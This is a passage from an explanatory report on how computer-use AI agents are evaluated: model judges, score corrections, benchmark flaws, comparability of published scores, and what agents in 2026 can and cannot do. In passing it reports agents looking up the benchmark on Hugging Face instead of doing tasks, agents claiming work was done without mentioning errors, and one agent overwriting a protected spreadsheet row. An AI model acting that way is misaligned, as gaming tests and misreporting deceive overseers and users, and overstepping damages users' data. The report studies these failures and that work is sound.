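| WebJudge with GPT-5.2 | 7 | 57 | 26 | 29 |
| Universal Verifier with GPT-5.2 | 1 | 32 | 8 | 31 |

WebJudge became stricter with a stronger model, and on the first set it rejected more than half of the real successes. The Universal Verifier writes criteria for each task and selects separate screenshots for each criterion. Rosset and colleagues emphasize that it almost never accepted a failure, but it still rejected nearly a third of the real successes, so its scores would be too low for a good agent.

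The human verdicts are uncertain too. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

An agreement score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. On the Online-Mind2Web runs, human graders scored only 0.53 to 0.57 with each other, and the Universal Verifier scored 0.58 with the human verdicts. When the graders saw the verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues take this as evidence that the graders had overlooked mistakes. Some graders may also have deferred to a confident explanation.

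A judge validated on one benchmark may do worse on another. On the WebRetriever tasks, Dong and colleagues found that WebJudge agreed with people in only 75.1% of cases with o4-mini and 81.0% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Their own judge, which used the same Claude model but also received the requests the browser had sent to the website, reached 91.2%. These requests contain the exact search terms and filter settings, which a screenshot may not show, for instance because a price filter has scrolled out of view.

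### Correcting a score for the judge's mistakes

If researchers know how often a judge errs in each direction, they can estimate the true success rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. The true-pass rate is the share of real successes that the judge accepts. The judge's observed score is a mixture of correct and false passes:

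observed = true rate × true-pass rate + (1 − true rate) × false-pass rate

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed − false-pass rate) ÷ (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

Suppose a judge passes 90% of successful runs and 20% of failed ones. If it passes 60% of an agent's runs overall, the agent's true success rate is (0.60 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20), or about 57%. In 100 runs, the judge would pass about 51 of the 57 successes and 9 of the 43 failures, for a total of 60.

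The correction is small here because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. The same judge would report a 34% success rate for an agent that really succeeds 20% of the time, and 86.5% for one that succeeds 95% of the time. It overestimates agents whose true success rate is below two thirds and underestimates those above it. It also shrinks the differences between agents, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 7.

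The error rates come from a limited number of runs that people have graded, which adds uncertainty. Suppose the 60% comes from 300 runs and the error rates from another 200, half of them real successes and half real failures. Lee and colleagues' variance formula then gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 57% plus or minus 10 points. Ignoring the judge's mistakes would give a misleadingly narrow interval of about plus or minus 5.5 points.

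*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable with a poor judge, one whose true-pass and false-pass rates are close together. At 60% and 50%, for example, the denominator is only 0.1, so a one-point change in the observed score moves the estimate by ten points.

Correcting one agent's score with the judge's error rates on another agent assumes that the judge errs equally often on both. From the counts above, WebJudge's true-pass rate was about 84% for Operator but 76% for Claude 3.7, and its false-pass rates were about 17% and 10%. Correcting Claude's 47.3% with the Operator rates gives about 45%, which is further from the human figure of 56.3% than the uncorrected score was. Researchers therefore need to grade a sample of runs from each agent by hand, or at least check that the judge's error rates are similar across agents.

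### An agent that does nothing

Sometimes a score is meaningless even though the grader works as designed. Zhu and colleagues distinguish outcome validity from task validity. Outcome validity means that the grader passes a run if and only if the agent did the task. Task validity means that an agent can do the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to test.

A grader can pass an agent that does nothing, as happened in τ-bench, where agents handle customer requests for an airline and a shop. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct result is an unchanged database. An agent that returned empty replies, without looking up a ticket or reading a rule, also left the database unchanged. It scored 38% on the airline tasks, more than an agent running on GPT-4o.

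The order-1042 task could have the same flaw. If the order had already left the warehouse, the right result would be no change, and an agent that never opened the shop would pass. The grader should then also check that the agent told the customer why it could not change the address. OSWorld has a mild version of this problem because some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, and an agent that declared every task impossible would score about 8%.

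Zhu and colleagues turned such cases into a checklist for benchmark designers. Among other things, designers should:

- clear out everything that earlier runs left behind
- keep the answers and the grading files out of the agent's reach
- provide a program that solves each task, to prove that it is possible
- look closely at odd results, such as agents that fail easy tasks and pass hard ones
- measure how well a model judge agrees with people
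- report simple baselines and the uncertainty of the scores.

Of ten popular benchmarks assessed with the checklist, seven had problems with task validity and seven with outcome validity. In one programming benchmark, agents had access to the tests that would grade them, so an agent could in principle have scored 100% without solving anything. Errors can also make scores too low. In OSWorld, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks no longer worked because the websites had changed, which lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points.

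### Repairing OSWorld

OSWorld's maintainers published extensive repairs in the same month. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that about ten people spent two months addressing more than 300 reported problems. The team had already spent over 400 hours on checks before the first release. They concluded that "providing reliable rewards consumes more human resources than we imagined".

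Many of the problems were false fails, where acceptable work was marked as failing. One task asks the agent to set two paragraphs to double line spacing, and the original grader accepted only one way of treating the empty line between them. Another task asks for a change to the background of the code editor VS Code. The designers believed VS Code could not do this, so the expected answer was that the task was impossible. Agents found an extension that could do it and were marked as failing.

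XLANG Lab mostly changed the graders rather than the instructions, to keep old and new scores as comparable as possible. The new graders accept more solutions, including those with small differences in colors and images or with formatting that doesn't affect the content, such as a dollar sign in a currency column. For many web tasks, they check the page's address instead of its HTML, which changes more often. The lab also replaced some websites that blocked agents and extended the booking dates in travel tasks.

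Other repairs were to the starting environment. In one task, the agent has to insert an image at the cursor. The setup program sometimes tried to place the cursor before the document had finished loading, so the agent started from the wrong position. The setup program now waits until the document is open.

These repairs did not fix everything. The research organization Epoch AI reviewed a later version with 361 tasks. One reviewer examined every task and a second checked a random sample. They found serious errors in about 10% of tasks, a rate they consider normal for AI benchmarks. One task is to find rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but its grader also requires a noon pickup time, which the instruction does not mention. Another is to zoom out "a little bit" in a spreadsheet, but its grader accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%.

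About another 10% of tasks depend on live data from the internet, so their difficulty can change from one month to the next. The review also questions how much OSWorld tests the use of a screen and mouse. An agent can do about 15% of the tasks in a terminal, a window for typed commands, and in a further 30% it can replace much of the clicking with scripts. For instance, it can fill the blank cells of a spreadsheet by writing a few lines of Python. This is a good way to do the job, but a higher score may then reflect better programming.

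Many instructions are also ambiguous. One instruction is to align a text box to the right, and Epoch AI's two reviewers could not agree on whether this clearly meant the text or the box. Real users may be just as vague, so guessing what they mean is a useful skill, but it is different from operating the program.

Contrary to XLANG Lab's description, Epoch AI reports in its review that the July 2025 release changed most of the task instructions, and that the maintainers have changed about another 10% since. If so, scores from before and after the release are less comparable than the maintainers had hoped.

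### An audit of 150 failures

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, July 2026), by a different team from WebRetriever's, examined 150 runs that graders had marked as failures. Of these, 57 came from OSWorld-Verified and 93 from four web benchmarks. Two language models independently reviewed every run. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those on which the models disagreed.

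The audit found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. In 10.7% of the runs, the agent did the task but the grader rejected it. In another 4.7%, the task was broken. The evidence was unclear in 3.3%, and the remaining 122 runs were genuine failures.

| Benchmark | Runs marked as failures | Successes rejected by the grader | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
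| OSWorld-Verified | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |

In WebArena, one agent correctly identified the five posts that recommended a single book, but the grader rejected its answer. AssistantBench sends agents to the live web, where some ran into CAPTCHAs or a search engine that no longer worked. One OSWorld task asks for the battery level of a virtual machine that has no battery. WorkArena checks particular records in business software. Its graders gave no wrong verdicts in the 24 runs sampled, but that is too few to show that they are reliable.

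The eight successes that the grader rejected in OSWorld come from the repaired version. After the maintainers had worked through 300 problems, agents were still finding valid solutions that nobody had anticipated.

The exact percentages are uncertain because reviewers disagreed about which verdicts were wrong. On the 104 runs that all four reviewers examined, the share they considered wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. Removing screenshots also reduced the number of successful runs that the models found had been marked as failures, from 14 to 8 for one model and from 10 to 6 for the other. Grading mistakes are therefore harder to find when a benchmark publishes only a log of actions.

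The audit covers only failures, so it cannot estimate false passes, as the auditors point out. It therefore cannot show whether the benchmarks' scores are too low overall. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks. If 10.7% of its 40 recorded failures were really successes, its true score would be about 64. But if 10% of its 60 recorded passes were also false, its true score would be about 58.

For the same reason, the 10.7% cannot go into the correction formula. It is a share of recorded failures, whereas the formula uses the share of real successes that the grader accepted. Calculating that share would require auditing the recorded passes too.

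## When are two agents' scores comparable?

Two agents' scores are comparable if both agents did the same tasks under the same conditions and the same grader judged the results. Published scores rarely meet this standard. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 long desktop tasks, and Anthropic reported 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1. These numbers don't show which model is better at operating a computer, because the two companies used different versions of the tasks and the grading.

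Two agents' scores are comparable only if the agents were tested with the same task release, grader, step budget, tools, reasoning effort, number of attempts and harness. Changing most of these can move a score by several points, and changing the harness has moved one by more than thirty.

### What has to match

A benchmark's tasks change when its maintainers repair them. OSWorld 2.0 had one release on June 24, 2026 and another on August 8, and Steel.dev warns that they differ in both tasks and grading. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported a score of 70.6%. Anthropic later retested Opus 5 on the August release with further repairs, and the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reported that Opus 5 scored 75.4%. Comparing Opus 5's July score with Fable 5.1's September score would show an improvement of 7.3 points, but the improvement was 2.5 points when both models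 were tested under equal conditions.

Sometimes a benchmark's maintainers let testers run different sets of tasks. Xie and colleagues let testers of the original OSWorld leave out the eight tasks that need Google Drive. An agent that passes 310 of the remaining 361 tasks scores 85.9%. On all 369 tasks, the same agent could score from 84.0% to 86.2%, depending on how many of the eight it passes.

The grader can differ even when the tasks are the same. According to the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, 11.5% of the score comes from checks by a language model, and testers choose that model. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 as the grader. The *LongHorizon-Harness* report (2026) used Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus as the grader, the agent and the simulated user whom the agent can ask for information. A different grading model can change the partial score by at most about 11.5 points. It could change binary completion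 by more, because one rejected checkpoint is enough to fail a task.

A step budget can decide which agent comes out ahead. The OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard gives results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 at three budgets:

| Step budget | GPT-5.5, completed in full | GPT-5.5, partial score | Opus 4.7, completed in full | Opus 4.7, partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 13.0% | 46.7% | 4.6% | 20.3% |
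| 300 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 13.0% | 39.8% |
| 500 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 13.9% | 49.1% |

GPT-5.5 completes nearly three times as many tasks as Opus 4.7 with a limit of 150 steps, but Opus 4.7 is slightly ahead with a limit of 500. Their tools also differed, since only GPT-5.5 could send several actions at once. If a group of actions counts as one step, GPT-5.5 could do more within a small step limit.

OpenAI's launch page has a similar case from cybersecurity. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on a test limited to 300 turns, and 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits.

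Sending several actions at once also helped Claude Opus 4.8 when it had the full 500 steps. The share of tasks it completed rose from 18.5% with one action at a time to 20.6%, and its partial score rose from 49.3% to 54.8%.

Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model thinks before it acts. Higher effort usually improves results, but not always. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 9.3% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks at medium effort and 8.3% at maximum effort, a difference of one task that may well be chance. Its partial score rose from 33.9% at medium effort to 41.5% at maximum, and the cost per task rose from about $14 to $22.

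The number of attempts can affect scores in two ways. Some agents try each task several times and submit the best attempt. On OSWorld-Verified, the agent framework Agent S3 with GPT-5 averaged 62.6% with one attempt per task and scored 69.9% when it could choose among ten attempts. Developers can also repeat the whole benchmark and decide which result to publish. Anthropic averaged five runs of OSWorld 2.0, whereas Google, according to Steel.dev, reported the best of three for Gemini 4 Argon. Agent S3's ten single-attempt runs had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With that much variation, the best of three runs would be about 1.3 points above the average.

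The harness can have the largest effect on a score. The older model o3 scored 23.0% on OSWorld-Verified by itself and 56.0% inside a framework called Agent S2.5, both with 100 steps. The effect was smaller but still large for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. *StateAct* describes a harness in which the agent works mainly through code and hands the few jobs that need clicking to a helper. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 26.9% of tasks on OSWorld 2.0, up from 20.6%.

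Harnesses also fail, and testers then have to decide how to count the failed runs. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of office and research tasks, Anthropic scored two of its models roughly three points higher than the public leaderboard did. Anthropic traced the gap to runs in which the leaderboard's harness produced no record of any work, which the leaderboard counts as failures. Safety filters cause a similar problem. Fable 5.1 received zero on OSWorld 2.0 tasks where its filters intervened, so its score reflects the product that customers get and probably understates what the model can do.

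### Reading OpenAI's table

The computer-use table on the GPT-6 Astra launch page lists OSWorld 2.0 scores of 72.6% for Astra, 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70.2% for Claude Opus 5. It lists no OSWorld 2.0 scores for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some reports have attributed the 70.2% to Fable 5.1, perhaps because the score's footnote mentions Fable 5.1's system card. But the footnote only explains which results OpenAI decided not to use.

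These are partial scores, so Astra's 72.6% is not the share of tasks it completed, which OpenAI does not give. In Anthropic's tests, an agent with a partial score of 77.9% completed only 41.7% of tasks, so Astra's completion rate is probably also far below its partial score. The scores also cover only the offline subset of the August release, which may be easier or harder than the full set.

OpenAI states in a footnote that the Claude scores use the official settings, "and not the modified tasks and modified grading" from Anthropic's card. Anthropic had repaired some task setups and grading programs and reported the faults to the benchmark's creators. It then retested its older models with the same repairs, so its card's comparisons among Claude models are reasonable. Comparing those scores with another company's results is riskier. Developers tend to find grading mistakes by studying their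 own model's failures, so their repairs may correct more successes wrongly marked as failures for their own model than for a rival's. OpenAI was therefore right to leave the 77.9% out of its table.

The scores of OpenAI's Astra and Claude Opus 5 are not perfectly comparable. The benchmark's creators ran Claude, while OpenAI ran its own models. OpenAI also reports the highest score at any effort setting, which favors a model tested at more settings. Suppose a model is equally good at five settings and its scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the five will on average be about 2.3 points above its true level, nearly as much as Astra's 2.4-point lead over Opus 5. Astra's 6.9-point improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is better evidence, because OpenAI ran both models.

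A different setup can produce a much larger gap in scores. The later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026).

### Separate tracks for models and agents

One way to deal with different harnesses is to rank models and complete agents separately, as Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, does. Its model track covers models that work from screenshots, without an accessibility tree or special tools for running code. Claude Fable 5 led that track in August 2026 with 86.0%. The full list also includes agent frameworks, which may add code, several cooperating models or repeated attempts. Intelligence-Indeed Agent, which could run code, led the full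 list with 90.2%.

The 4.2-point gap therefore doesn't show that Intelligence Indeed has a better model than Anthropic. The full list has clearer examples of what a framework adds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% in the model track and 81.5% inside a framework called Pointer Agent. Pointer Agent scored 83.6% with Claude Opus 4.7, slightly more than the newer Opus 5 scored without a framework. The model track is better for comparing models, and the full list for choosing an agent to use.

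Even within the model track, some models had 100 steps and others 50 or 15. Xie and colleagues run the official tests themselves under common settings, which at least removes differences between companies' own test procedures. However, most rows on the leaderboard come from a single run, so their listed standard deviation of 0.0 means only that there was no second run to compare.

### One configuration with two scores

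The OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5 twice at maximum effort with several actions per turn. One row shows 44.33% of tasks completed and the other 31.43%. The leaderboard does not explain the difference. Together with the system cards and OpenAI's table, there are five partial scores for this one model:

| Source | Tasks | Partial score | Completed in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | The release available in July | 70.6% | Not given |
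| OpenAI, September | Offline subset of the August release | 70.2% | Not given |
| Anthropic, September | August release with further repairs | 75.4% | 39.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard, higher row | Not stated | 77.7% | 44.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard, lower row | Not stated | 68.3% | 31.4% |

The July card reports its 70.6% as a "success rate", but Steel.dev lists it as a partial score. Steel.dev's label must be right, since Opus 5 completed only 39.6% of the tasks even after the repairs.

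The leaderboard lists Opus 5 twice at each of its five effort settings, so a typing error is unlikely to explain the two rows. Someone seems to have tested the model in two separate rounds, most likely on different task releases. The lower row is close to Anthropic's July result, and the higher row is close to its September result, which came after the repairs.

The percentages also suggest that some tasks are missing. No whole number of tasks out of 108 gives 44.33% or 31.43%, but 43 out of 97 gives the first and 33 out of 105 gives the second. If the testers left out tasks on which the harness crashed, they would have raised both scores. Counting the missing tasks as failures would lower the scores to 39.8% and 30.6% and reduce the gap from 13 points to 9. The first score would then nearly match Anthropic's own figure. This is a guess from the arithmetic, and only the run records could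 confirm it.

Other models have conflicting scores too. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 27.3% of tasks according to the leaderboard, but 23.1% according to Simular, which sells a competing agent called Sai. A write-up of a September talk on *OSWorld 2.0* puts Fable 5.1 above 45%, while Anthropic's card reports 41.7%.

### How large a lead could be chance?

Even under identical conditions, one agent may come out ahead because the benchmark happens to contain more tasks that suit it. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error. For an agent that completes a share *p* of *n* tasks, it is

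standard error = √( *p* (1 − *p*) ÷ *n* )

For Claude Opus 4.8's 20.6% on the 108 tasks of OSWorld 2.0, this is √(0.206 × 0.794 ÷ 108), or about 3.9 percentage points. For GPT-5.5, which completed 13.0%, it is about 3.2 points. If the two runs are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squares:

√(3.9² + 3.2²) ≈ 5 points

The lead of 7.6 points is therefore about 1.5 standard errors. Two equally good agents would differ by at least that much in roughly 13% of such comparisons. Researchers usually want a lead of about two standard errors before they rule out chance, which would take about 185 tasks for a 7.6-point lead.

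But the runs are not really independent, because both agents did the same tasks. Some tasks are easy for nearly every agent and others are hard for nearly every agent. These tasks add to the uncertainty in each agent's score but tell us little about which agent is better. A comparison task by task removes this shared part. Let *b* be the number of tasks that only agent A completed and *c* the number that only agent B completed. Then

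difference = (*b* − *c*) ÷ *n*

standard error = √( *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n* ) ÷ *n*

Suppose A completes 22 of the 108 tasks and B completes 14, which is close to the real scores. If both complete 12 of the same tasks, A alone completes 10 (*b* = 10) and B alone completes 2 (*c* = 2). The standard error is then 3.1 points, and A's lead of 7.4 points is 2.4 standard errors. If they share only 3 tasks, then *b* = 19 and *c* = 11, the standard error is 5.0 points, and the lead is about 1.5 standard errors. The totals are the same in both cases, so readers can't tell from the published percentages how strong the evidence is.

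Researchers can make this comparison only if testers publish the result of every task. Some of this data exists for OSWorld 2.0, as a Stanford page on the benchmark lists 1,835 released results on individual tasks from eight systems.

Repeating the benchmark has a limited effect on the standard error, because it averages out an agent's luck on each task but the tasks stay the same. If half of the variance behind the 3.9-point standard error came from luck during the run, five runs would reduce the standard error to 3.0 points, and no number of runs would bring it below 2.8. Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two agents on the same tasks, where the choice of tasks affects both.

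Partial scores need a different calculation because an agent can earn anything from 0 to 100% on a task. If each agent's scores on single tasks have a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference between two agents' average scores on 108 tasks has a standard error of about 4 points when the runs are treated as independent, and more on a smaller subset. Astra's 2.4-point lead over Opus 5 could then easily be due to chance, although a task-by-task comparison might show otherwise.

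### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor and colleagues built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, first released in October 2025, to test many agents under common conditions. Their software runs agents on hundreds of virtual machines at once and records each run and its cost. They tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering programming, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000.

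Kapoor and colleagues vary the model, the harness and the benchmark separately. This lets researchers compare models in the same harness, or harnesses with the same model, which is impossible with scores collected from different companies' announcements. For example, they ran models on Online-Mind2Web's web tasks in two harnesses, Browser-Use and SeeAct.

"Holistic Agent Leaderboard" found that more reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of its comparisons, and that cost and accuracy often had little to do with each other. On Online-Mind2Web, Browser-Use with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40% at a cost of $1,577, while SeeAct with GPT-5 scored 42% for $171. These models are long out of date, so the results are weak evidence about current agents, but they show that a table of accuracy alone can hide a ninefold difference in price.

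Kapoor and colleagues also used language models to search the records for odd behavior. Some agents had looked for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, instead of solving the task.

A shared harness can understate a model's ability, though, because developers often train and adjust a model for their own harness, and it may do worse in someone else's. The leaderboard then shows fairly how models perform in that harness, but not necessarily how well each could do in its own. Testing each model in several harnesses reduces this problem but multiplies the cost.

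Cost is a bigger obstacle for newer benchmarks with longer tasks. Kapoor and colleagues paid less than $2 per run on average. According to Steel.dev, one pass through OSWorld 2.0 with Claude Opus 4.7 cost about $3,870. At that price, testing nine models five times each would cost about $174,000, more than four times as much as Kapoor and colleagues' entire study. Steel.dev notes that reproductions without the benchmark's authors are still rare.

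Publishing the conditions with every score costs much less. Epoch AI records the reasoning setting, tool setting, step budget and estimated cost for each OSWorld 2.0 result it collects. To explain Opus 5's two scores, the testers would also have to publish the task release and the number of tasks they graded.

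## What can agents do today, and where do they still fail?

The best agents of late 2026 make almost no mistakes on short, clearly described tasks. On workflows that typically take a person an hour or two, the highest published completion rates are a little above 40%, about twice the best result from June.

### Short office tasks

The most recent evidence on short tasks is *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (December 2026), a study by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The company wrote 52 tasks for the browser versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. In its example, a small table of supplies lacks the total for June. The agent clicks cell C5, types 200 and saves. A program then checks that C5 contains 200 and that the other cells are unchanged.

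The agents worked only from screenshots. They could click, type, scroll and switch tabs, but had no document text, accessibility tree or direct access to the files. Most tasks allowed 120 turns, and every task had a two-hour time limit. The grader gave partial credit for each correct item in the saved file.

With partial credit counted, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. Most of the missing points came from two tasks in which the agent had to follow a drawn line. Opus 5.5 scored 100% on the other 50 tasks, so it must have earned about half of the points on those two.

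Artificial Analysis examined where seven models lost points and found that misreading the screen caused 48% to 100% of each model's losses. Five of the models, including Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, lost no points to mistakes in clicking, typing or saving. For four models, 29% to 54% of the lost points were on items the model got wrong on every attempt, so retrying did not help with those.

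The agents rarely disclosed these mistakes. In 349 (87%) of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported that the work was done and mentioned no limitations. Many of these attempts probably came from weaker models, because the leading models lost so few points. But a misread number is hard for any agent to report, because the agent has no sign that the number is wrong.

The company also ran the tasks without a browser, giving the models tools to run code and view images. The top models scored two to three points higher, at a half to a third of the cost. An attempt cost $0.087 with code and $0.17 in the browser for Terra, and $0.94 and $2.90 for Opus 5.5. On 25 longer banking tasks, using code cut Terra's cost by about 80%. When the user can hand over the files, working through the screen mostly wastes money. The customer in the order-1042 task can't hand them over, because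 the order is in the shop's database.

Artificial Analysis had planned to publish these tasks as a benchmark. It tried several ways of making them harder, but none produced fair tasks that separated the top models on browser use. "Solved" is a reasonable word for this kind of task, in which a short brief describes a definite change to a file, but it is too strong for office work in general, where working out what to do is often a large part of the job.

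### Other short tests

Older benchmarks for short tasks are also close to saturation. The top scores in Yutori's August table were 97.7% on Online-Mind2Web and 86.0% on the model track of OSWorld-Verified.

The leading models already had similar scores on OSWorld-Verified in June. The companies' own results, collected by R&D World (2026), were 85.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 85.0% for Fable 5, 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78.7% for GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found serious errors in about a tenth of OSWorld's tasks, so a better agent has little room to score higher.

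Some tests on live websites were harder for the agents available in June. Browser Use, which develops both the benchmark and the harness, reports in *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* that Fable 5 scored 80% on 100 tasks that include long searches, forms and downloaded files. This was 12 points above GPT-5.5, and the run cost $580.87, or almost $6 per task. Stronger models have appeared since, so the score is best read as a lower limit on what agents can do now.

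Models have also become much better at finding the right place to click. ScreenSpot-Pro tests whether a model can locate a named element on the crowded screens of professional software. OpenAI reports scores of 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Tasks in a user's own accounts

A personal assistant also has to know things about its user. The user might say, "Send my open order to wherever I'm staying next week." The agent would have to find the hotel in the user's calendar or email before it could change the delivery address.

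MyPCBench tests this kind of task using an invented user with logged-in accounts. It has 184 tasks across 17 web applications. The best result in Yutori's table is a self-reported 62.0%, which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 achieved by July. The table labels this score "Perfect", so it appears to count only fully completed tasks.

Opus 4.8 has a binary completion score on two other desktop benchmarks as well, which allows a rough comparison:

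| Benchmark | Typical length of a task | Opus 4.8, completed in full |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | About 30 steps | 83.4% |
| MyPCBench | About 46 steps | 62.0% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | About 318 tool calls | 20.6% |

The step counts come from different models, and the tasks differ in more than length. MyPCBench tasks are only about 50% longer than OSWorld's, so length is unlikely to explain the whole 21-point drop between them. Having to look up personal information may explain some of it.

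### Long workflows in OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab built OSWorld 2.0 because high scores on short tasks were weak evidence that an agent could finish longer work. Its 108 workflows take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the first OSWorld. About 70% of the new tasks take a person more than an hour, and about 65% need at least two applications or services.

The tasks run on a desktop with ordinary programs and 31 websites that the testers host themselves, including copies of an email service, a bank and a team chat. The designers filled these with matching names, dates, amounts and old messages. A grader checks the final state against an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task.

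Unusually, the environment can change during the run, because an email or chat message may arrive with new instructions, and the agent can question a simulated user, a language model that answers only from facts the designers have given it. An agent can therefore fail by not reading a message or by not asking a question. However, the designers list only ten tasks with changing conditions and six in which the agent needs to ask the user something.

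According to *OSWorld 2.0*, about 90% of the tasks came from a small group of trained annotators. They studied each field through tutorials and documentation, tried out the software, and drew on online discussions and their own work. The designers also interviewed professionals, which produced good tasks but was too expensive to do often. The workflows therefore have realistic details, but most reflect how an informed outsider imagines professional work. Before each task was released, two people completed it and several agents tried it, to expose impossible instructions and loopholes in the grading.

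### The expense-claim task

Steel.dev quotes the instruction for one task: "Please help me submit a reimbursement claim in the ExpenseFlow system." The agent has to find everything else it needs on the computer.

A guide to ExpenseFlow, an old-fashioned company website, is already open. The agent has to read it to learn which account codes to use and which documents to upload. The receipts and electronic tickets are in the user's email, and the travel charges are on the bank's website. The agent has to find the correct amounts among irrelevant details and match them to the charges. The form also requires personal information that is missing from the instruction and the guide, but the agent can find it in an expense report the user submitted earlier.

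While the agent works, a new email can change what it should claim, so it has to revise its plan and recheck earlier decisions. The files also don't resolve an inconsistency in the evidence, so the agent should ask the user about it before submitting the claim. Finally, it should review the completed form.

None of these steps is especially hard on its own. The agents XLANG Lab tested could read the rules for the account codes, compare the bank charges and submit the report, but the submitted claim could still have wrong fields or missing supporting documents. Claude Opus 4.7 kept track of much of the evidence over a long series of clicks, but submitted a claim with errors in the details of the daily allowances and attachments. It could earn a good partial score for this work even though the user would still have to correct the claim.

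### The results of June 2026

XLANG Lab tested seven models with screenshots and a budget of 500 steps. Claude Opus 4.8 did best on both binary completion and partial score.

The two metrics together also show how far agents got on the tasks they did not finish. A completed task has a partial score of 100%, so

average on unfinished tasks = (partial score − binary completion) ÷ (1 − binary completion)

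| Model | Completed in full | Partial score | Average on unfinished tasks | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% | about $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% | about $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% | about $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% | about $22 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | 19% | about $2 |

Opus 4.8 was ahead of GPT-5.5 mainly because it finished more tasks, and it used about six times as many output tokens to do so. On unfinished tasks, the two models got about equally far.

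Longer tasks were much harder to finish. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in this comparison completed more than 10% of those that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any that take longer. If there were only a few tasks in this longest group, the lack of any successes could be due to chance. With ten tasks, for instance, an agent with a 10% chance on each would complete none about a third of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

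Some tasks that are quick for people were hard for agents. Of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for the agents (the models' average partial score was above 70%), while 44.4% were hard (the average was below 30%). These percentages are consistent with a group of only nine tasks, so they are weak evidence of a general pattern. But XLANG Lab's explanation is plausible. A person can close a moving pop-up or check an edited video at a glance, while an agent that sees only occasional screenshots can't.

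### How the June agents failed

XLANG Lab examined runs by Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3 to learn why agents failed, because scores alone didn't show this. It noted whether each agent had handled a particular difficulty, failed because of it or never properly faced it. For example, an agent might fail a task that involves a late message without getting far enough to receive it.

The agents had the most trouble with hidden state, meaning task information that the instruction doesn't give and the current screen may not show. They failed to infer unstated facts, lost track of long lists of items, and did not resolve contradictions between old and new records. One example of hidden state is the personal details in the earlier expense report. A person would probably remember filling in a similar form, but the agent has to work out that an earlier report might exist and then search for it.

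Agents also dropped constraints they had already read, such as a required file format or a file-naming rule. The agent's harness and model have to preserve these details over hundreds of steps. XLANG Lab found that agents often kept them only in their reasoning or in a compressed summary, where exact amounts and rules could get lost.

In one purchase-order task, an agent must enter approved purchases in a spreadsheet as the rules change. One of them changes through a chat message that arrives when the agent is busy with a different request. Later, a correction alters how much the agent can spend and which vendors it should choose. GPT-5.5 edited the code inside the spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 preserved the spreadsheet's structure but missed a colleague's approval of one purchase. Both failures would be easy to overlook in a finished spreadsheet.

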